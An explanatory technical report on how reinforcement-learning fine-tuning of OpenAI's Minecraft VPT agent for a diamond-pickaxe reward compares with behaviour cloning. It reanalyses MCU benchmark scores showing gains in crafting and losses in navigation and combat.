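# Behaviour cloning versus reinforcement-learning fine-tuning for open-ended agents: when reward maximisation narrows competence

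## What are behaviour cloning, reward fine-tuning and open-ended agents?

Behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training an artificial agent, a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Behaviour cloning (BC) trains the agent to copy recorded behaviour, usually that of people. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains it by trial and error, using a numerical score for how its own attempts turned out. Developers often use BC first to give the agent a broad range of skills, then RL fine-tuning to make it good at something in particular. This report is about how the fine-tuning affects the skills learned through BC. The effect matters most for open-ended agents, which face an unbounded range of tasks in one world and have no single final goal.

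*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case, a model that OpenAI trained to imitate people playing the video game Minecraft in web videos, then fine-tuned with rewards for obtaining the items that lead up to a diamond pickaxe.

### Two objectives

A policy is the function that maps what an agent has observed to probabilities over its next actions. Here it is always a neural network, and training means adjusting the network's weights, written θ. The expression π_θ(a_t | o_1, …, o_t) is the probability that the policy gives to action a_t at step t, after observations o_1 to o_t. Running the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of observations and actions in one episode. A demonstration is a trajectory that somebody else produced, normally a competent human.

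Cloning treats demonstrations as a prediction exercise. For one demonstration of length T, training lowers the loss

$$L_{BC}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

where each a_t is the action the demonstrator took. The logarithm of a probability near 1 is close to zero and that of a tiny probability is a large negative number, so the loss is high wherever the policy gave little chance to what the person did. Nothing in the formula refers to success. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, make the point explicit in their definitions: the "expert" can be any policy at all, good or bad. When the model is a language model, whose actions are word fragments, the same procedure usually goes by the name supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

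RL needs a reward, a number that the environment or the experimenter assigns after each action. Baker and colleagues gave their agent an eighth of a point for each wooden log, up to eight logs, and eight points for each diamond pickaxe. The objective is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\big]$$

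where τ is a trajectory, r_t the reward at step t, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. At γ = 0.999, the value in the Minecraft work, a reward 1,000 steps away (50 seconds of play) keeps about 37% of its weight.

The subscript τ ∼ π_θ in the expectation means that the average runs over trajectories the policy itself generates. Cloning learns from a fixed set of recordings, whereas RL in this form learns from on-policy data, which the current policy produces. *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling* (2023) distinguishes the "behavior policy", which collects the data, from the "target policy", which training improves; data are on-policy when the two are the same. A typical algorithm runs the policy, works out whether each action led to a better or worse outcome than that policy's average from the same situation,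 and raises or lowers the action's probability accordingly.

RL can learn nothing about an action the policy never tries. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) proves that cloning from too few demonstrations can cause this problem. The cloned policy gives zero probability to actions missing from its data, even ones the demonstrator sometimes takes, so RL that starts from this policy may never discover that those actions were the best ones.

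A toy case shows how the two objectives differ. Suppose a player in a clearing can chop a tree or pick a flower, and 70% of the recorded players chop. If the policy chops with probability p, its average cloning loss is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. The clone therefore picks flowers three times in ten, as the recorded players do. If instead the policy is trained for reward, and a log earns one point and a flower none, the expected reward is p, which is highest at p = 1. The best policy then never picks flowers, even though picking them carries no penalty. This is quite general. OpenAI's *Part 1*, a teaching page on the basic concepts of RL, points out that some optimal policy always picks a single action in each state.

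Copying the whole mixture also has drawbacks. *Behavioral Exploration* (2025) describes a case where demonstrators usually take one action and rarely take another that leads to a second goal. The clone can still take the rare action but hardly ever does. Clones also copy human inactivity. Baker and colleagues found that people press nothing in 35% of frames, because they are waiting, thinking or fetching a drink. An early clone often stood idle in more than 95% of frames, until the developers cut idle frames from the data.

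Cloning can also garble the mixture. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) formalises the case where one observation allows several distinct, equally valid strategies. In an example from Baker and colleagues, half the players move forward and attack while the other half move left and drop an item. A policy that decides on each of the four keys independently will press each one half the time, so it will match a combination that players used in only two cases out of sixteen. The developers therefore changed how the model represents combined key presses. Cloning reproduces what people did only at the ideal minimum of the loss, and real clones miss that ideal in both directions.

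### Errors that compound

The classic objection to behaviour cloning is that mistakes compound over long tasks. The clone is trained only on situations that demonstrators reached. When it acts by itself, a mistake can take it somewhere they never went, such as a pit in Minecraft that no recorded player would have dug. Its predictions are worse there, so another mistake becomes more likely.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how a clone's errors can compound. If a clone errs with probability ε per step in familiar situations, the probability of a first error during a task of T steps is about Tε, and that error can spoil up to T further steps. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, independent errors would add up to 0.1 mistakes per episode, and compounding errors to as many as 10. *A Reduction of Imitation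 Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger, in which the policy acts, an expert labels the correct action in every situation the policy reached, and training continues on the enlarged dataset. The expected number of mistakes then grows roughly linearly with T instead of quadratically, provided that the expert could recover from a single bad action within a few steps. DAgger requires an expert to be available throughout training. On-policy RL also trains on the situations the policy reaches, but it needs a reward there instead of an expert.

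Foster and colleagues argue that the quadratic bound overstates the problem for the logarithmic loss given above. They prove that the shortfall grows only linearly with task length when the expert is deterministic and one policy network serves every time step. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the clones' shortfall did not grow with longer episodes when measured on a reward scale adjusted for length. Quadratic growth remains unavoidable in the worst case for experts who act with some randomness, as human players surely do. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that error can grow exponentially with task length when actions are continuous. This result matters more for robots than for the Minecraft model, whose developers sort mouse movement into 11 steps per direction. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still ranks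 the mismatch between training and deployment situations among the main obstacles to trusting a cloned policy.

### Keeping a tuned policy near the original

Fine-tuning changes the weights of a network that already has skills. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of those skills when training on new data overwrites the weights that hold them. It is an old problem with neural networks and can follow either kind of tuning. Baker and colleagues describe a further problem in RL, where an agent can lose a skill that is useful only late in a task while it is still learning the early steps, before the skill has earned any reward.

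The usual safeguard needs a measure of how far the policy has moved. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is

$$KL(P, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Suppose P is the clone from the clearing, which chops with probability 0.7 and picks flowers with probability 0.3. Some tuning with a reward for logs changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.15. Further tuning, to 0.99 and 0.01, raises it to about 0.78. If the probability of picking flowers fell to zero, the divergence would be infinite.

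The order of the arguments matters. With the tuned policy first, the same two shifts give about 0.12 and 0.31, and complete loss of the flowers gives only 0.36. The penalty for abandoning something the original policy did is much heavier when the original comes first.

A KL penalty adds this quantity to the training loss, multiplied by a coefficient ρ. The Minecraft developers used ρ·KL(π_pt, π_θ), with the frozen pretrained policy π_pt as the first argument. They report that a high ρ kept the agent from pursuing the reward properly, while a low ρ did not protect its old skills. According to *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), such methods are a popular and particularly successful way to build on a cloned policy, because demonstrations are expensive and cloning a few is seldom enough in a complex environment.

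### Minecraft as a test of breadth

Testing whether an agent has kept a broad range of skills requires a world with many unrelated things to do. Minecraft, a game of blocks in a randomly generated landscape, has no set objective, and people farm, fight, explore, trade and build in it. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for Minecraft agents, contains 3,452 "atomic" tasks in 11 categories. Each task has one goal, such as sleeping in a bed, shearing a sheep or climbing a mountain. The benchmark also combines these into longer tasks.

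The controls make even simple tasks hard. The VPT agents see the screen and operate a virtual mouse and keyboard 20 times a second, and they must use drag-and-drop menus to make items. To collect one log while already facing a tree, an agent must hold the attack button for 60 consecutive steps. A policy that pressed it at random half the time would succeed about once in 10^18 attempts. RL from a blank start therefore gets almost nowhere, whereas an agent that starts with cloned habits can reach the first rewards.

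Among these activities, the standard target for RL has become a long chain of tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones. The player hits a tree to get logs, turns the logs into planks, and turns the planks into sticks and a crafting table, which unlocks more recipes. Planks and sticks make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine cobblestone. Cobblestone makes a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, the furnace smelts the ore into ingots, and the ingots make an iron pickaxe, the first tool that can mine diamonds. Three diamonds and two sticks then make a diamond pickaxe. Baker and colleagues found that proficient players took a median of 50 seconds (about 970 actions) to make the crafting table, 2.3 minutes to make stone tools, and more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to make the diamond pickaxe.

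The chain of items leading to a diamond suits RL because each item is easy to detect and score. But it covers only a small part of the game, since a player can get a diamond without a bed, a sheep or a snow golem.

### Agents with and without instructions

How to interpret an agent's scores depends partly on whether it can be told what to do. An instruction-conditioned agent has a policy of the form π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, g), where g is a goal supplied as text, an image or a video. The MCU comparison includes VPT and two such agents. STEVE-I takes written instructions, and GROOT takes a reference video of the task. The VPT models in that comparison have no g and do whatever their training has made likely given what is on the screen.

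Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried adding instructions by tuning one version on the captions of videos in which players talk about their plans. That version collected more seeds, wood or dirt when given a sentence about collecting them, but it did not respond to requests for flowers or hunting. When instructed to make a wooden pickaxe while holding the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one, since that is what players usually make at that point.

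A benchmark can still test an uninstructed agent. MCU sets up a scene with everything the task requires, such as a bed in front of the agent, and an automatic judge scores the video of what follows. A low score is ambiguous because the agent may be unable to use the bed or may have walked off to chop a tree. An agent with a goal input can also ignore its goal, as the caption-trained version did, but for an uninstructed agent this ambiguity affects every task. Reward tuning is likely to make the ambiguity worse because it is meant to change what the agent does by default.

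Zheng and colleagues found that the diamond-tuned VPT model did well on tasks close to its reward, such as making a crafting table from nothing, and poorly on unrelated tasks. In this report, narrowing means a fall in performance outside the fine-tuning target, compared with the same model before fine-tuning. The diamond agent raises the question of what happens to a broad agent's other abilities when it is tuned on one reward, and whether more cloning would have done better. The question also arises in robotics. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) write that developers who reuse a robot's experience under new conditions must determine, among other things, whether adaptation preserves earlier capabilities.

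If tuning narrows an agent's competence, the cause may be RL itself, the narrowness of the particular reward, or how far training moved the model, whatever the method. These explanations are hard to separate in the Minecraft case, where a single tuning run combined RL, one narrow target and more than a million episodes of practice. The clearest evidence would come from tuning two copies of the same starting model towards the same target, one on demonstrations and the other on reward.

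## How was the Minecraft diamond agent trained, and what did each stage add?

Baker and colleagues trained the diamond agent in three rounds, two of cloning and one of RL. They first cloned behaviour from a very large collection of web videos to produce the foundation model, VPT (foundation). They then did the same with a smaller set of videos showing the opening minutes of the game, which produced VPT (BC). Only the last round, which produced the diamond agent, VPT (RL), used a reward. Comparing VPT (RL) with VPT (BC) therefore isolates the effect of the RL round, while comparing it with VPT (foundation) also includes the effect of the second round of cloning.

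### Labels for 70,000 hours of video

Cloning requires a record of the player's key presses and mouse movements, but a web video shows only the screen. To recover these inputs, the developers built an inverse dynamics model, a network that predicts the player's action at each frame of a video clip. They hired players at $20 an hour, recorded their inputs along with the screen, and trained the network on 1,962 hours of these recordings.

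This kind of labelling is easier than acting. A policy has to predict the player's next move from past frames alone, and that move depends on what the player intends. The labelling network takes in 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play, including frames from after the action. If the view swings to the right between two frames, the mouse moved right, regardless of the player's intent. On recordings it wasn't trained on, the network labelled 90.6% of key presses correctly and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement.

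Searches for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" found about 270,000 hours of video. The developers kept only clean footage of survival mode, where players start with nothing and must gather or make what they need. That left about 70,000 hours for the network to label. Many of the searches were for beginners' guides, first episodes and new worlds, so even this broad collection probably leaned towards the early game.

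Far less labelled play would have been enough. Baker and colleagues trained labelling networks on different amounts of it, then trained clones on the labels each network produced. The clones crafted nothing when the network had less than 10 hours of labelled play, and they improved little beyond 100 hours, which cost about $2,000.

### What the first clone could do

The foundation model has 0.5 billion parameters. Its training made 30 passes over the labelled video and took about nine days on 720 GPUs. The model then played 2,500 hour-long games, in which it chopped trees, turned logs into planks and sometimes made a crafting table. It also swam, hunted animals, ate berries and mushrooms, made dye from flowers, fought zombies and took items from village chests. Like human players, it climbed by jumping and placing a block underfoot.

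The model did few of the harder tasks reliably. The hired players made an average of 5.44 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 0.19 for the model. It got no further than the crafting table in the sequence that leads to diamonds.

The model's play stopped improving about a third of the way through this training. Yet when the developers tuned snapshots from the run on recordings of people building houses, the later snapshots ended up better. The extra training had evidently added something that didn't show in the model's play before tuning. Baker and colleagues use the same idea to explain the RL stage. The training videos showed people smelting iron in furnaces, so the model might have some latent ability to smelt, even though it never smelted iron on its own.

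### Cloning on narrower data

The developers tried two smaller datasets, each meant to improve play in the first few minutes of a new world. The gains below are given as multiples of the foundation model's rates.

| | Early-game videos | House-building recordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | First five minutes of selected web videos | Hired players building a simple house |
| Amount | About 3,000 hours | About 420 hours |
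| Action labels | Inferred by the labelling network | Recorded from the players |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 times | 213 times |
| Planks | 6.1 times | 59 times |
| Logs | 4.3 times | 7 times |
| All crafting | 5.5 times | 59 times |
| New behaviours | None | Wooden tools, mining cobblestone, stone tools |

The early-game videos were a subset of those the model had already trained on, so fine-tuning on them taught it little new but changed how often it did things it could already do.

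The model learned new behaviour from the house-building recordings, which it had not seen before. Many of the players had begun by making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools, often within two minutes, and the tuned model did the same. The recordings also had true action labels and came from the same game engine as the tests, whereas web videos can look different. Baker and colleagues suspect that their larger models had become too specialised to the look of web video and adapted quickly when tuned on footage from the test engine. Some of the 213-fold gain may therefore come from skills the model already had and could now apply.

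The figure is also odd. If it refers to the same hour-long games as the 0.19, the tuned model made about 40 crafting tables an hour, seven times as many as the hired players, and a player rarely needs more than a few. Cloning on a narrow dataset can evidently exaggerate a habit too. But the developers also saw this model hunt and raid villages more often than before. Their statistics cover only gathering and crafting, so they do not show whether either dataset made the model worse at anything else.

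### What the "diamond reward" pays for

For the RL stage, the developers set the agent the goal of obtaining a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world. A single reward at the end would have done little to help an agent that could barely make a crafting table. According to OpenAI's announcement of the model, the developers made the task tractable by rewarding every item in the sequence leading to the pickaxe.

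The researchers built the list of rewarded items by working backwards from the diamond pickaxe to logs, then added coal, torches and some spare logs, which people find useful along the way. Wood and stone items have a base value of 1 point, items that involve coal 2, iron items 4 and diamond items 8. If the agent needs several of an item, the base value is divided among them. Otherwise the agent might collect planks, which are rewarded up to 20 times, and neglect the crafting table, which is rewarded once.

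| Item | Number rewarded | Points each | Points for the full number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Stick | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
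| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Diamond | No limit | 8/3 | 8 for three |
| Diamond pickaxe | No limit | 8 | 8 for one |

Everything before the first diamond adds up to 24 points, and three diamonds and one diamond pickaxe add 16 more. An agent that never found a diamond could therefore earn 60% of the points for a complete run. The term "diamond reward" is loose, because the reward covers a whole chain of gathering, crafting, mining and smelting. It is still narrow by Minecraft's standards, since food, shelter, animals and building earn no points. Once the agent has collected the maximum rewarded number of every other item, only more diamonds and diamond pickaxes raise its score.

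Rewarding each item can also steer the agent towards a worse plan. Once it has a wooden pickaxe, the agent can earn the cobblestone reward soonest by digging straight down and leaving the crafting table behind. But the next item, a stone pickaxe, requires a crafting table. Spending a few seconds picking the table up first would delay the cobblestone slightly but get the agent the stone pickaxe much sooner.

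### Tuning on the reward

The developers used phasic policy gradient, a variant of the widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Both algorithms train a value function alongside the policy to estimate how much reward will follow from the current situation, then compare the outcome of each action with that estimate. PPO also clips its loss, which removes the incentive to move the policy far from its previous version in a single update.

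Phasic policy gradient alternates between two phases. The "wake" phase updates the policy and the value function, using each piece of recorded play at most once. The "sleep" phase reuses the recorded play up to six times to improve only the value function, while a KL term keeps the policy from changing.

Clipping compares the policy only with its own recent version, so thousands of small steps can still add up to a large change over the whole run. A separate KL penalty, measured against the frozen pretrained policy, tied the agent to its starting behaviour.

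The RL run lasted about six days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs. In roughly 4,000 iterations, the agent played about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, or some 233,000 hours. The early-game cloning stage had made two passes over 3,000 hours of video. The RL stage used a learning rate about nine times lower, so hours are not a direct measure of how much each stage changed the policy. Even so, comparing the two stages' side effects means comparing brief training on familiar material with much longer training on a new objective.

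Baker and colleagues ran the RL stage on a smaller model, of about 248 million parameters, to save computing power. The cloning gains in the earlier table come from the 0.5-billion-parameter model, so they are not a baseline for the diamond agent. However, the foundation model, the early-game clone and the diamond agent were all released at this smaller size, so others can compare the stages without a difference in model size.

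### Results against human players

The finished agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Hired players trying to make a diamond pickaxe reached the same milestones in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes. The agent matched or beat the players at the first two, but it made the diamond pickaxe in only about one in eight of the episodes where it found diamonds, compared with roughly four in five for the players.

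The comparison is rough. Under the instructions that Baker and colleagues published with the model, human players had 20 minutes, excluding time in menus, and were asked not to look for villages or other easy sources of diamonds. The agent had ten minutes per episode and no such restriction.

Even so, the RL stage added a great deal. Neither the foundation model nor the early-game clone made even a wooden pickaxe in the main tests. The diamond agent explored caves, mined in efficient patterns, returned to crafting tables it had placed, and burned old wooden pickaxes as fuel once it moved on to iron. Baker and colleagues believed it was the first agent to make a diamond pickaxe.

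### Which parts of the recipe mattered

Baker and colleagues also ran the RL stage with parts of the recipe missing.

| Start of the RL stage | KL penalty | Reward per episode | Furthest progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | No | Almost none | Occasional sticks |
| Foundation model | Yes | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game clone | Yes | About 25 | Diamond pickaxe |
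| Early-game clone | No | Low | Crafting table |

Starting from random weights, the agent never learned to collect logs reliably. It got sticks by breaking leaves, which requires no wood. This failure is less general than it looked in 2022, because DreamerV3, presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, and practises on the predictions. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one standard RL algorithm and suggest model-based ones as a next step. Their result shows that this algorithm needed to start from behaviour learned from humans when it had to use a mouse and keyboard.

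The run that started from the foundation model learned every main step as far as iron ore and furnaces but failed to smelt an ingot. Its reward of about 13 is consistent with this, since a full set of wood and stone items plus three iron ore is worth 12 points. Baker and colleagues think the foundation model was too unlikely to smelt iron, even when it had the ore and a furnace. A round of cloning on early-game videos was enough to overcome this problem, although it had taught the larger model no visible new behaviour.

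The choice of clone also mattered. In a preliminary comparison with somewhat different settings, the developers started RL from each of the house-building and early-game clones. The house-building clone was better at crafting and led at first. After 800,000 episodes, the early-game clone overtook it slightly and showed signs of smelting iron, so the developers used it for the main run.

Removing the KL penalty did the most damage to the run that started from the early-game clone. The agent's progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes, and it learned to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, which the early-game clone could already get. Baker and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting. While the agent was still learning about logs and planks, it probably lost its latent skills for later items, such as the wooden pickaxe.

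This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, because the penalty had two other effects. It steered exploration by pushing the agent towards what people tend to do when it estimated that its actions were equally valuable, and human-like actions are far more likely to lead to progress than random key presses. It also limited large updates. Without it, the developers had to cut the learning rate to about a seventh of the normal rate, at which the agent did not even learn to collect logs. A direct test of forgetting would give the stalled agent the materials for a wooden pickaxe and compare its success with the early-game clone's. Baker and colleagues instead inferred the loss from the stalled progress.

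Each of these results comes from a single training run, because repeating the runs would have cost too much. Baker and colleagues argue that deep-learning runs tend to vary little. The gaps between rewards of almost zero, 13 and 25 are probably too wide to be due to chance. But chance could easily explain why the early-game clone narrowly beat the house-building clone, and a second run might well have produced a diamond-pickaxe rate other than 2.5%.

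### A penalty designed to fade

The KL penalty did not stay at full strength. Its weight ρ started at 0.2, and after every iteration the developers multiplied it by 0.9995. After n iterations the weight is therefore

$$\rho_n = 0.2 \times 0.9995^{\,n}$$

and over a run of about 4,000 iterations it shrinks to 0.2 × 0.135, or about 0.027.

| Iterations | Episodes played (approximate) | Penalty weight |
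| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 1,000 | 350,000 | 0.121 |
| 2,000 | 700,000 | 0.074 |
| 3,000 | 1,050,000 | 0.045 |
| 4,000 | 1,400,000 | 0.027 |

The penalty's weight halved about every 1,400 iterations. At 100,000 episodes, where the agent without a penalty got stuck, the weight in the main run was still 87% of its starting value. The penalty gave the most protection while the agent was learning to get the early items and had not yet earned any reward from the later ones.

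In the toy example, where a log earns one point and a flower nothing, the cloned policy picks flowers 30% of the time. If training maximises the expected reward minus ρ times the KL divergence from the clone, the best policy picks flowers about 5% of the time at ρ = 0.2 and about 0.8% at ρ = 0.027. Rewards in Minecraft are on a different scale, so the percentages do not carry over, but the direction of the change does. Even the full penalty allows a large shift towards whatever earns points, and the faded penalty allows an almost complete one.

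Baker and colleagues intended this. They explain that the decay protects the model's skills early on and guarantees that the agent can eventually maximise the reward, however much its behaviour has to change. They wanted to preserve old skills because some would help the agent reach a diamond, not to keep it good at shearing sheep or building houses. By the end of the run, little in the training objective favoured keeping those skills.

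A more recent diamond agent, Dreamer 4, also uses such a penalty, in another form. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it to obtain diamonds with mouse and keyboard actions from recorded play alone, using a hundredth of the data behind OpenAI's cloned agent. They cloned first, then applied RL inside a world model with a KL penalty of weight 0.3 towards a frozen copy of the clone. Their penalty puts the tuned policy first in the divergence, which penalises abandoning an old behaviour less than the reverse order would. But they also froze the main network during RL and trained only the small output networks for actions and values, which left the rest of what the model had learned unchanged.

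In the notes released with the models, Baker and colleagues describe the versions fine-tuned with reinforcement learning as "less general" than the behaviour-cloned ones, though very good at getting through the sequence of tools quickly. They give no measurements to support the remark.

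## What happened to the diamond agent's other skills?

Other researchers have since compared the diamond agent, VPT (RL), with the clone it started from, VPT (BC), on two broad sets of Minecraft tasks. The clone scored higher overall on both. On MCU, the larger benchmark, the overall gap was small, but individual skills changed more. The diamond agent became worse at exploring and fighting but better at crafting, even for items unrelated to diamonds. On SkillForge, which uses human judges, it came last of six agents.

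### How MCU sets and scores a task

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write game commands to create the scene for each MCU task. In their example for mining iron ore, the commands place the ore within a few blocks of the agent and put a stone pickaxe in its inventory. They also add coal ore and a wooden pickaxe, which cannot mine iron. GPT-4o then reviews the commands and the game runs them. If either check finds an error, GPT-4o tries again.

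In an atomic task, the agent starts with the materials it needs, so the score reflects one skill and not the preparation for it. Compositional tasks either combine several goals or start the agent without materials, as in making a crafting table from scratch.

GPT-4o also judges the runs. It first writes criteria for the task, then looks at one frame every 1.5 seconds of play and scores the run from 0 to 1 on six dimensions. The main dimension, task progress, gives credit for each key step, so an agent can earn points without finishing the task.

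Task progress is therefore very different from a success rate. Hafner and colleagues report that a fine-tuned VPT clone obtained logs in 84% of 1,000 episodes, planks in 65% and a crafting table in only 4.7%. On MCU, VPT (BC) scores 0.30 for making a crafting table from scratch, presumably because the judge gave it credit for logs and planks.

Zheng and colleagues checked GPT-4o's judgements by asking 20 expert players to rate videos of agents and people. Over 227 ratings, GPT-4o's task-progress scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the players' scores, almost as high as the 0.83 correlation between players who rated the same video.

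GPT-4o judged some kinds of task less reliably than others. The players also compared pairs of videos, and Zheng and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o picked the one players preferred, using the F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs up to 100. GPT-4o scored 100 on survival and exploration, 85 on building, 73 on mining and 62 on crafting. Two open models scored higher on crafting, at 80 and 73. GPT-4o's weakness on crafting matters because the diamond agent's largest gain on atomic tasks was in crafting.

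### Scores on 35 tasks

The main comparison uses 30 atomic tasks, five from each of six categories, and five compositional tasks. All are in "simple" mode, which has few distractions. When the task is to sleep in a bed, for example, simple mode puts the bed in front of the agent on an empty plain, while "hard" mode puts the agent and the bed inside a furnished house. Each agent attempted each atomic task with 30 random seeds, which vary the starting conditions.

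| Category | VPT (BC) | VPT (RL) | Tasks where RL scored higher | Tasks where RL scored lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0 | 5 |
| Tool use | 0.24 | 0.20 | 2 | 3 |
| Crafting | 0.41 | 0.55 | 4 | 1 |
| Mining | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| Combat | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0 | 5 |
| Building | 0.11 | 0.18 | 4 | 0 |
| Compositional | 0.19 | 0.34 | 3 | 1 |
| All 35 tasks | 0.353 | 0.334 | 14 | 19 |

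The two agents tied on the remaining two tasks. I calculated the category means above from the individual task scores, because several averages that Zheng and colleagues print do not match those scores. For VPT (BC), they print 0.36 for combat and 0.13 for compositional tasks, but the scores average 0.44 and 0.19. For VPT (RL), they print 0.22 for mining and 0.23 for building, but the scores average 0.25 and 0.18. The printed averages halve the fall in the combat score, from 0.16 to 0.08. They also make the diamond agent the best of the four agents at compositional tasks, whereas GROOT is slightly ahead when the averages are calculated from the task scores.

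The mean over all 35 tasks fell by only 0.019, but the average task moved by 0.15 in one direction or the other. These are the tasks that moved by 0.20 or more:

| Task | VPT (BC) | VPT (RL) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make a crafting table from scratch | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Craft a clock | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Craft a cake | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Craft a crafting table | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Mine a diamond from scratch | 0.30 | 0.50 |
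| Explore | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Sleep in a bed | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Craft a diamond sword | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Fight a sheep | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Fight skeletons | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Fight zombies | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Find villages | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Climb a mountain | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Find a forest | 0.87 | 0.55 |

The largest change by far is the gain in making a crafting table from scratch, which the agent had practised in more than a million episodes. Excluding this task doubles the fall in the overall mean to 0.038.

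The gains on cakes and clocks are less expected, since neither item earned any reward. A cake takes milk, sugar, eggs and wheat, and a clock takes gold and redstone, a mineral. But the agent makes both by opening a crafting table and dragging ingredients around a menu, as it does for a pickaxe. Reward tuning gave the agent far more practice with these menus than a few passes over human play could, and some of that skill may have carried over. Snow golems aren't needed to get diamonds either, and the score for them rose from zero to 0.13.

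The judge may have inflated the crafting gains. GPT-4o wrote its criteria under instructions to distinguish, for crafting tasks, whether the agent opened the recipe book, the in-game list of things to make. An agent that habitually opens crafting menus could therefore gain points on any crafting task without making the right item. Counting finished cakes and clocks would settle this, but the published scores combine partial and complete success.

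### Does the diamond agent "significantly underperform"?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that VPT (RL) does well on tasks aligned with its reward and "significantly underperforms on tasks unrelated to its target". Testing this requires splitting the 35 tasks into the six that lie on the rewarded chain and the 29 that do not. The six are finding diamonds, mining iron ore, mining diamond ore, mining a diamond from scratch, and making a crafting table both with and without the materials to hand.

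| Group | Tasks | VPT (BC) | VPT (RL) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the rewarded chain | 6 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Other navigation, and combat | 9 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| All other tasks | 20 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The claim holds for navigation and combat, where the diamond agent scored lower than the clone on every task and about a third lower overall. On the other 20 unrelated tasks, the diamond agent scored slightly higher, so the claim does not hold there. The categories are the benchmark's own, but separating out the two that fell most may exaggerate the contrast.

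The clone scored 0.10 or less on seven of those 20 tasks, including building a pillar, making a snow golem and planting seeds, so those seven could hardly have shown a loss. On the other 13, where a loss would have been easier to see, the mean rises from 0.37 to 0.39.

The claim about alignment has exceptions. The diamond agent scored higher than the clone at getting a diamond from scratch, but lower at mining diamond ore and iron ore placed nearby.

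Across all 29 unrelated tasks, the mean falls from 0.36 to 0.31. The changes vary so much from task to task that this fall is only about 1.6 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance. "Significantly" therefore describes the results for exploring and fighting much better than those for unrelated tasks as a whole.

### How much could be chance?

Zheng and colleagues give no error bars, but scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most about 0.5. The mean of 30 runs therefore has a standard error of at most 0.5/√30, or 0.09, and the difference between two agents' means has a standard error of at most 0.13. In this worst case, a difference on a single task must exceed about 0.25 to pass the usual 95% test. Only three tasks show a difference clearly above that: making a crafting table from scratch, finding a forest and crafting a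 clock.

Averages over several tasks are more precise. For a category of five tasks, the worst-case threshold is about 0.11. The falls in navigation and combat and the rise in crafting exceed it, as does the rise in compositional tasks if those also had 30 runs each. The changes in tool use, mining and building are smaller than the threshold. For the mean over all 35 tasks, the threshold is about 0.04, twice the actual fall. The real noise is probably smaller than these thresholds imply, since most runs will not score exactly 0 or 1.

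Some scores, however, may rest on fewer than 30 runs. In a separate test, Zheng and colleagues compared GROOT in simple and hard modes on six tasks, with 10 runs in each mode. All six simple-mode averages are identical to those in the main comparison, which should come from 30 runs. Of the 70 scores for the two VPT agents, 61 are exact multiples of 0.05, but only about a fifth of averages over 30 runs would normally be. Either the researchers rounded many scores coarsely or they averaged them over few runs. If each task had only 10 runs, only the change in the navigation category would pass the worst-case test.

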